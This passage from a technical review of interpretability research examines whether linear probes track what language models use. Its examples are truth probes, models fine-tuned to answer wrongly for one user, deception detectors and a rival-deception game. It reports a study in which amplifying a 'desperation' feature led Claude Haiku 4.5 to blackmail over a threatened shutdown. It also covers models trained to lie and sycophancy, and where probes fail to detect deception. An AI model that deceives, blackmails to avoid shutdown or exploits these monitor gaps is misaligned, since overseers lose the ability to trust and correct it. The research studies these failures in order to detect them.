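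Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is true of any property that the prompt fully determines, but it is little help to someone monitoring a model. The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two activations is greater than zero. It doesn't establish how large the distance is, or whether the same direction separates a property across different prompts, which is what a linear probe needs. Someone monitoring the model could run SIPIT to recover the prompt, but they usually have it already. To find out whether a passage is in French, for instance, they would still need a method for recognising French.

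## Information that can be read but is not used: counting objects and judging truth

Interventions can separate the distinctions a network uses from those that are only present in its activations. Two recent studies combined interventions with probing, one on a network that counts objects in pictures and the other on a language model that judges whether statements are true. In both, a probe was a poor guide to what determines the answer.

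### Following a count through a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps one token for each. An extra token, usually labelled CLS, collects information from the patches through attention, and the network computes its answer from this token. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on an empty background. The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three. After training, the network made no errors, even on new images.

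Huang and Chang's main patching experiments compare two images. One contains a square and a rectangle, and the network outputs 2. The other contains only the square, in the same place, and the network outputs 1. They patched tokens from each run into the same layer and position of the other run.

In the early layers, copying the rectangle into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patches over the rectangle in the two-object run changed it from 2 to 1. This is the expected result if each token describes only its own part of the image, because the copying in effect adds or removes an object.

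The square is a more revealing test because it appears in both images. Copying its middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the other run raised the answer to 2, and the reverse patch lowered it to 1. A token that described only the square would not have changed the answer, so by this depth it must hold some information about the rest of the image, which attention has brought in. Copying the summary token changed the answer only in the final layers.

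Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

| Layers | Probe on an object's token | Effect of patching that token | Probe on the summary token | Effect of patching the summary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | Changes the answer if it adds or removes an object | Poor | None on the answer |
| Middle | Improving but inaccurate | Changes the answer, even for an object in both images | Rises above 90% | None on the answer |
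| Final | Above 90% | None on the answer | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

The object tokens affect the answer in the middle layers, even though the probe reads them poorly there. By the final layers, the probe reads them well but they no longer affect the answer. The count is then easy to read even from empty patches, but like the tone of voice in Qwen2-Audio, it has little or no influence on the answer.

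The network's design explains part of this. The answer comes from the summary token alone, so nothing in the other tokens can affect it after the last layer. But in an example with four objects, patching the object tokens at the tenth layer already no longer changed the answer, even though later layers could still have read them.

The summary token has the opposite problem in the middle layers, where the count can be read from it but does not yet determine the answer. Huang and Chang suggest attention is still adding information to it from the patches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the summary token holds 0.3 times the count at a middle layer, and later layers add 0.7 times the count from the patches. A probe could read the count perfectly from the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on. But moving the token from the two-object run into the one-object run would give 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3,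 which is still closer to 1 than to 2.

The middle-layer object tokens probably hold only a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. With a four-object image, copying the rectangle's activation also gave 2, and copying a square's as well gave 3 at some layers, but no combination they tried gave 4. A probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, while a patch only had to make one answer more likely than another. A token that indicates only "more than one object" could be enough for the patch but not for the probe. The probes may also underestimate what the tokens hold, because they were trained on about 750 examples and each activation has 768 numbers.

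Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they say their account of how the count travels through the network is preliminary. They tested one network on one artificial task.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A probe's direction can combine several things, only some of which the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The task came from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), in which a model judges factual statements as True or False under an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or a neutral one. In that study, probes on Gemma's first ten layers stayed within about three points of chance, and accuracy peaked at layer 21. Tiwari and colleagues probed layer 20 under the deceptive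 instruction. Their probe, a single direction in the residual stream, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

To divide this direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation h as a sum of a few features from its large learned set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its activation strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, or ablate it by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from h. The autoencoder for Gemma's layer 20 had 16,384 features.

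Tiwari and colleagues ranked these features in two ways. The first ranking uses the size of w · dᵢ to measure how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights w. The second measures how much a tiny change in fᵢ changes the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The other 88 features in the first ranking's top 100 were outside the second's.

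They then ablated features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with 12.2% of answers changed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

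A further comparison used 16 features in every group:

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's ranking alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers.

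The experiment is better evidence about what drives True and False answers than about deception. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 and was right 40% of the time, whereas a model that fully obeyed the instruction to deceive would always be wrong. Ablating 16 shared features pushed the model towards "False" but did not make it more honest. The ablation changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell to 33%.

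### Why the probe's weights cannot settle the matter

The probe's score is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over the autoencoder's features, where fᵢ is a feature's activation and w · dᵢ is its alignment with the probe. Ranking features by alignment alone ignores fᵢ, so a feature that is rarely active can rank first.

Suppose features P, Q and R have alignments of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 with a probe, and their activations on a certain statement are 0, 4 and 5. They contribute 0, 2 and 1.5 to the probe's score. Suppose also that the model scores "True" 2 points higher than "False", and that removing R would lower this margin to −1 while removing P or Q would not change it. Only R affects the answer, though it has the weakest alignment. P's activation of 0 shows that it has no effect here, but the activations of Q and R don't show which of them affects the answer, because that depends on how later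 layers respond to them.

Improving the probe cannot remove this limit, because a probe on layer 20 depends only on that layer's activations and the labels. If someone replaced all the later layers, the probe's weights would stay the same, but different features might determine the answer, as in the small networks with outputs 3y and y + r1 − r2.

Equally good probes can also have very different weights. Tiwari and colleagues trained a second kind of probe with various penalties on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data never fell below 98%, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely. Of all the features in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest one, only 7% were in both.

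Even so, a probe can help find the features that matter. The most effective group of features in the table came from combining the probe's weights with the features' activations, without any information about later layers. Removing those 16 features changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). Tiwari and colleagues still needed the ablations to discover this.

The autoencoder may also miss information that a probe reads. In a test on another model, Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the signal of a probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. Ablating the autoencoder's features changed about a third of the probe's verdicts on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones.

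Models may differ in how much they use the information that can be read from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that two Llama models scored fairly well on both readability and use for the relation between a concept and its broader category. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but changing the corresponding directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

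### Removing a direction may leave the information in place

Tests of this kind go back to amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict labels from BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

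| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently used parts of speech at this point but did not need information about where phrases start. The last row is much weaker evidence, because 738 of 768 directions is nearly the whole activation, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage. The results also depend on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing the information about phrase starts reduced accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

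Many later studies removed only the direction of a single probe. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is not enough, using an activation that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, removing its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The output changes if later layers use only the first number, even though y is still present, and stays the same if they use only the second, even though the network may depend entirely on y.

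Jiang checked this in small networks trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combine permutations, or count open brackets. The networks covered five architectures, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the accuracy measured before the removal in 58 of 60 cases.

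On the first two tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by less than 5%. Repeatedly removing directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. Two larger pretrained networks, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task. These losses probably understate how much the networks depend on the information, since in most of the pretrained runs a new probe could still read some of it after Jiang had removed 256 directions. The method also removes only what linear probes can find.

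An experiment on one small Mamba network shows what evidence of real disuse might look like. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the network still did its task as well as before.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues against checking an intervention by training new probes on the altered activations. The network's weights are frozen, so unlike a new probe, it cannot learn to read y from a new place. The objection is fair when an ablation changes the output, because the change shows that the network was using what the ablation removed. It is less convincing when the output stays the same, since later layers may already have been reading another copy of y. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, also warn that redundant copies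 or alternative pathways can preserve a behaviour.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's direction in Gemma, 18.1% of the model's answers changed, which shows that it uses something along that direction. The other 81.9% did not change, but this is not evidence that the model can do without information about truth, because other directions may contain it too.

### Where a concept forms

Jiang also found that probe accuracy and the damage from removing the probe's direction peaked at different layers. When Pythia-160M counted brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where the network's own accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points. One possible explanation is that the residual stream can carry a result forward well past the layers that computed it.

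*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these stages by finding a "belief layer". This is the layer where the probe's average score, over examples that have the property, rises most from the layer before. If the averages were 1, 2, 9, 10 and 10, the belief layer would be the third, although the fourth and fifth score higher. The layer's probe must also be nearly as accurate as the best one. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of the model above, the belief layer was 14 for truthfulness and 22 for toxicity, even though probes could detect toxicity from early layers on.

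At these layers, Palit and colleagues traced which features raised the probe's score and which made the model's next token more likely. They used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but breaks down the computation of a feed-forward layer instead of an activation. For toxicity, ablating the features that mattered only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. When they ablated the features that mattered only to the token, the token changed every time and the average score was 101.8. This second result is less surprising, because they had selected those features for their large effect on the token.

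The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Ablating the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases and reduced the probe's score from 41.9 to 29.8. Ablating the features shared by the probe and the model changed the next token in 67% of cases and reduced the score to 2.9. In the larger Gemma model, too, shared features affected the answer more than probe-only ones.

The belief layer is a useful correction to choosing the layer with the highest accuracy, but it still measures readability. Activations tend to grow with depth, and the score is not adjusted for their size, so a steep rise may partly reflect larger activations. The method also selects a layer even when a model barely represents the concept. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, it selected layer 1, where the probe was right only 55.2% of the time and removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on its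 score.

### Downstream connections

Ablating every candidate feature on every prompt would be slow, so it would be useful to predict which ones matter. In Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and directly promote green-related words. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, both features were active. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

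The first feature fed later features for naming colours, including one that promotes saying "green", while the second fed features for writing the numerical codes that specify colours in software. When Goel and colleagues asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A feature that has no effect on one prompt can therefore determine the answer to another.

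To rank connections, they multiplied the weights linking two features by a measure of how often the features are active together, so that links that rarely matter in real text count less. They tested the method on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

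| Information given for each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts plus downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions of a feature therefore predicted its effect barely better than chance, and downstream connections helped modestly. Goel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

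The researchers also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features they tried had downstream connections to acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail when they strengthened it. This shows that strengthening the feature can cause blackmail, but not how often the feature does so in ordinary use.

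## Truth in models trained to answer wrongly for one user

If a language model always answers truthfully, a probe trained to predict the correct answer may have learned what is true or only what the model is about to output. The two differ in a model that represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small, specialised dataset. They were working on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021. The aim is to find a pattern in a model's activations that tracks the truth even when nobody can trust the model's output or check it.

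### Two sets of answers

Mallen and colleagues assembled 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Every question has a correct label and a second label that follows a plausible but faulty rule. They trained eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion weights, separately on each dataset, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to give the correct label when the prompt contained the name Alice and the faulty one when it contained Bob. They used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the existing weights without changing them, to disturb the original models as little as possible.

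In the addition dataset, the model judges whether a sum is right. Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

| Statement | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68 | True | False |
| 23 + 45 = 78 | False | True |
| 23 + 45 = 63 | False | False |

In another dataset, the model judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but Bob's rule depends on whether the city lies east of Greenwich. Bob's answers therefore agree with Alice's on many questions, and are neither random nor simply the reverse of hers.

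### Training on Alice, testing on Bob

The main test trains a linear probe on Alice's prompts and applies it to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the model's output matches the correct answer, so the probe can rely on either. To find out which it learned, Mallen and colleagues scored it only on the questions the model was trained to answer wrongly for Bob. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe tracked the correct answer, and 0 means that it tracked the model's output.

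Before running the experiment, the researchers considered three ways a model might represent the two sets of answers. It might represent only the answer that goes with the name in the prompt, in which case no probe could recover the truth from Bob's prompts. It might represent both answers regardless of the name, which they call context-independent knowledge. Or it might always represent the truth and adjust its output to fit the name at the end.

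In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still predicted the correct answer on Bob's. Probes trained on Bob's prompts and labels also tended to predict Bob's answers when the prompt named Alice. Both results are evidence for context-independent knowledge. The second is weaker evidence, because Bob's rules often depend on simple properties, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", which a model may represent regardless of whom the prompt names. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba and found that probes trained on Alice's prompts could also predict the correct answer on Bob's.

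### Choosing a layer

Probes on early layers found little signal of any kind. Probes trained on Alice's prompts transferred well to Bob's in the middle layers, but transfer became unpredictable in the later layers, where some probes predicted the model's output instead of the truth. A probe could score well on Alice's prompts and still do this.

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed the Earliest Informative Layer rule, which selects the first layer l that satisfies

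AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5).

Here AUROC(l) is the probe's score at layer l on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and AUROC_max is its best score at any layer. If five layers score 0.52, 0.71, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, the best is 0.46 above chance, and 95% of that is 0.437. The third layer is 0.44 above chance, so the rule selects it, although the fourth scores higher. If no layer qualifies, the rule selects the middle layer.

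The rule doesn't need labels for Bob's prompts, and in practice nobody would have those labels. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because of the layer pattern in these same models, so its success on those models is not an independent test.

The results also depend on the type of probe. Contrast Consistent Search needs almost no labels and looks for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one. Its probes rarely switched to following the output, even in late layers, but they were less accurate to begin with and recovered less of the truth overall than probes trained on labels.

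### How much of the truth the probes recovered

To compare datasets of different difficulty, Mallen and colleagues measured the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well a probe does at predicting the truth if it has learned Bob's answers from the last layer on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the score of a probe that has learned the correct answers from the last layer on Alice's prompts. On the hardest quarter of the questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87. A probe that scores 0.785 on Bob's prompts has therefore recovered

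(0.785 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.255 / 0.34 = 0.75,

or 75% of the gap.

The best method achieved this when it was trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on only the hardest quarter of Bob's. This setup imitates a situation in which people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. The method was a probe on pairs of prompts, one ending with each possible answer. When training and testing both included questions of all difficulties, it recovered 89%.

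The results behind these averages varied widely by dataset. On the harder test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap for the hemisphere questions but 49% for subtraction and 40% for a set of science questions. For a dataset about who wrote which books, the figure was −276%. The models had barely learned Bob's errors on that dataset, so the floor and the ceiling were both about 0.64 and the formula divided by a number close to zero.

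The type of fine-tuning also made some difference. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same set of models with LoRA. The truth may be easier to find in a lightly modified model than in one trained more thoroughly.

### The last layer still encodes the truth

The truth is almost as linearly readable in the last layer when the models answer wrongly as when they answer correctly, even though probes transfer poorly from one name to the other in late layers. Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on the last layer, using Bob's prompts and the correct labels. On hard questions it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's prompts.

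A simple explanation is that a middle layer represents whether a statement is true, while a late layer also represents the answer the model is about to give. On Alice's prompts the two always match, so a probe trained on them can use either, and it may rely mostly on the coming answer. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels has to rely on the truth. The results fit this explanation, though Mallen and colleagues did not test it directly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise warns that a truth probe scoring below chance on deceptive answers does not by itself show that the truth was lost.

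Some of the 0.862 may come from probes reversing Bob's answers. The floor in the squaring dataset was 0.26, so a probe could score 0.74 there by reversal alone. Reversal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the floor for the hemisphere questions was 0.53, so a probe relying on Bob's answers would score about 0.5 with or without reversing them.

The retrained probe is of limited use for monitoring a model, because training it requires correct labels for the questions the model answers wrongly. Anyone who had those labels would have less need for a probe. Monitoring therefore depends heavily on whether a probe trained on cases people can check also works on cases they can't.

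Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the models use the directions that the probes found. They reflected each activation h about its average μ along the probe's direction w (a vector of length 1):

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w,

where ⟨h − μ, w⟩ is how far h lies from the average along w. An activation 3 units above the average ends up 3 units below it. In the middle layers, where probes transferred best, this had a fairly small effect on the answers given for Bob. Directions computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had much more influence than those found by logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. So the experiments are strong evidence that the truth is readable in the middle layers on Bob's prompts, but not that the model relies on it to produce Bob's answer.

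### Models told to answer falsely

A prompt can also make a model answer wrongly, without any fine-tuning. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple factual statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to be deceptive. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 98% to 16%, but Mistral-7B was still right 92% of the time under the deceptive instruction.

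Linear probes could predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False" under every instruction, and in Llama they were most accurate around layer 14 of 32. Long, Fu and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude that the models preserve the facts and that late layers merely select the opposite word. They may be right, but their probes are weak evidence for this because they trained a separate one for each instruction. If a model always obeys an order to answer falsely, its output is the exact reverse of the truth, so changing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. Good accuracy under the deceptive instruction therefore can't show whether a layer represents the truth or the coming output. It would be more informative to train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it under the deceptive one, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice and Bob.

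The study also compared sparse autoencoder features across instructions. In Llama, the features active under the deceptive and truthful instructions differed most between layers 10 and 16. Truthful and neutral instructions produced nearly identical features, so a change of wording is not enough to cause such a shift. But the deceptive instruction also sets a different task, and the shift may reflect that rather than a change in how the model represents facts. The study did not test this by intervening on the features.

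Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested a probe in a different context from the one it was trained in. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied either the right or the wrong answer, and trained a probe on the model's activations at the answer to tell the two apart. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

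A probe trained on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts was more robust, but conversations could still reverse its output. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which an AI makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards the probe still classified general science questions correctly, but it scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted through the later layers. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the probe's classifications switched back and forth with the role. A science fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect.

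In the middle layers of the quirky models, a probe could follow the truth whatever the model was going to say. No such layers appeared in the Gemma conversations. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions with two sets of answers may lead a model to keep the truth separate from the persona, whereas a conversation may shift what it treats as true for the role it is playing. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in the models, the questions and the position of the activations.

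### How general truth directions are

If a model represented truth along one direction, a probe trained on any set of true and false statements would work on all the others. In an early test of this, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on one dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was right 82% of the time on new questions from that dataset but only 54% on average across eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%.

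Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have truth directions that range from ones that work for almost all statements to ones that work for only one kind. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

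The probes did badly on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy, where the model abandoned its earlier answer to a science question because a user with a doctorate preferred another. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as a lie. A probe trained on this second kind scored 0.28 on ordinary truths.

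A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. They are right if a general direction means one that classifies every domain, but such a direction can exist without the model having a single representation of truth. Suppose that factual statements have activations (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, and that answers to users have (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe trained on the factual statements uses only the first number, so it is at chance on sycophancy. A joint probe that adds the two numbers is perfect on both domains, although each domain uses a separate direction. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

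Their interventions are consistent with this. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted activations along truth directions and measured how much more probability the model assigned to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. Most domain-specific directions widened this gap slightly, while the general direction narrowed it slightly. A general direction may therefore help detect falsehoods even if the model does not use it when answering.

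Whether a probe transfers depends on its angle to other probes, provided one measures the angle in the right way. For two probes with weights a and b, Ying and colleagues compute

aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ describes how much the test activations vary in each direction. With a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), the ordinary cosine similarity is 0, which suggests that the probes have nothing in common. But if the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the formula gives (100 − 1) / 101, or about 0.98, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first number. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

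Training a model to be an assistant seems to make it represent sycophancy less like other kinds of untruth. In the 70B model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after. The Qwen models showed the same change only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the size of the effect depends partly on the probe.

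### Whether trained errors resemble deception

This research aims to catch models that deceive people for reasons of their own. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish that from conditioned deception, which is a learned response to a cue. An opossum playing dead misleads predators without any idea of what they believe, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. They argue that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably more like the opossum. It may not represent its answer as wrong, because training could have taught it that the name changes which answer is right.

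The wording of some quirky datasets supports this reading. The hemisphere prompts ask whether Bob thinks that a city is in the northern hemisphere, and the prompts about capitals, populations and authors have the same form. If Bob follows a faulty rule, the faulty answer accurately reports what he thinks. If the question is about Bob's opinion, it is less surprising that a model represents both that opinion and the truth. The arithmetic prompts only put the name before the answer, so the objection applies less to them.

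The names also made one of the original results look better than it was. Mallen and colleagues had trained an anomaly detector on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors mainly responded to the absence of the name Alice. They replaced each name with 16 names and tested the detectors on names not used in training. Detection became harder on most datasets, often much harder, and no method worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues describe the quirks as faulty heuristics rather than intentional deception. They also tried a probe modelled on one that had worked well on models trained to behave maliciously after a trigger, but it was much less effective on the quirky models.

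In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to make models that lie in a stricter sense, by stating what they believe to be false. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 new ones, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it chooses feminine word endings, which suggests that it has learned more than to repeat a denial.

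Two kinds of activation probe did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, to 0.75 for both, so the probes did worse partly because their thresholds no longer suited the new models.

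To test whether fine-tuning had caused the probes' poor performance, Cooney and colleagues prompted models without the fine-tuning to produce the same gender deception. The first probe was still near chance, so it did not generalise to this kind of lie. The second, which reads the activations as the model answers whether it has just lied, reached 0.85, so its poor performance on the fine-tuned models does seem to come from the training. However, the fine-tuned models learned from edited transcripts of a model following a prompt, and Cooney and colleagues caution that lies arising in some other way could have quite different internal representations.

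The Alice-to-Bob test also assumes that the model uses its knowledge of the truth in some cases, which a probe can learn from. Mallen and colleagues point out that a deceptive model might never do so. It could always produce its answers by a process that does not track the truth but happens to agree with it on every question that people can check. The probe's training data would then contain no examples of the model giving an answer because it is true, and people could not tell from the data that these examples were missing.

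## A truth probe that reads backwards at the last layer

A truth probe can fail on a model's false answers because the model no longer represents the truth at that layer, or because the probe learned something else that matched the truth on the honest answers it was trained on, as could happen in the Alice and Bob models. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, examines both possibilities in a game simple enough to control every label. In that game, one probe ranks a model's deceptive trials almost perfectly backwards, while another ranks the same activations perfectly.

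### The game and its labels

In each trial, the prompt tells a language model the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code in the prompt that changes at random from trial to trial.

| Speaker | Code | Truth (the secret bit) | Prescribed answer | Output letter |
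|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | L = 0, K = 1 | 1 | 1 | K |
| Rival | L = 0, K = 1 | 1 | 0 | L |
| Ally | K = 0, L = 1 | 0 | 0 | K |
| Rival | L = 0, K = 1 | 0 | 1 | K |

The prescribed answer is the one the rules require, whatever the model does. It matches the truth on every ally trial and is the opposite of the truth on every rival trial. The code lets the same letter stand for either answer. For example, K means 1 in the first row and 0 in the third.

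Jayabahu taught models the game by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. A false answer to a rival earned 1.5 points and a truthful one lost 2. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, correct play earns (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 points per trial, while always telling the truth earns (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5. Always lying earns (−1 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.25, which may have drawn some models away from correct play. Among models from four families, only Gemma-2-9B learned the game with these rewards and the original training settings.

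### Why ally trials cannot settle what the probe measures

Suppose a researcher trains one linear probe to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer, both on ally trials alone. The two labels agree on every trial, so the probes train on identical data and end up with identical weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Testing the probes on new ally trials cannot reveal whether they track the truth or the prescribed answer, because the labels agree there too.

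An invented example shows how the probe could follow either the secret bit or the prescribed answer. Let t be +1 if the secret bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let a be the same for the prescribed answer. Suppose a late layer holds two numbers, t and 3a. On ally trials a = t, so the activations are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Many weighted sums separate these, but the usual training method penalises large weights, which makes the weights proportional to (1, 3) and the score proportional to t + 9a. On rival trials a = −t, so t + 9a is −8 when the secret bit is 1 and +8 when it is 0. The probe's AUROC for the truth is therefore 0, although the layer's first number still gives the secret bit exactly.

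If an earlier layer holds (3t, a) instead, the score is 9t + a and the AUROC is 1. If the two signals are equally strong, the score is t + a, which is zero on every rival trial, and the AUROC is 0.5. So a layer can still hold the truth even when the AUROC is at chance.

The probe's two AUROCs on rival trials always add up to one. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial with a secret bit of 1, and s₀ its score on one with a secret bit of 0. Then

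AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀).

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials with a secret bit of 0, since the model should answer 1 there. This reverses the comparison:

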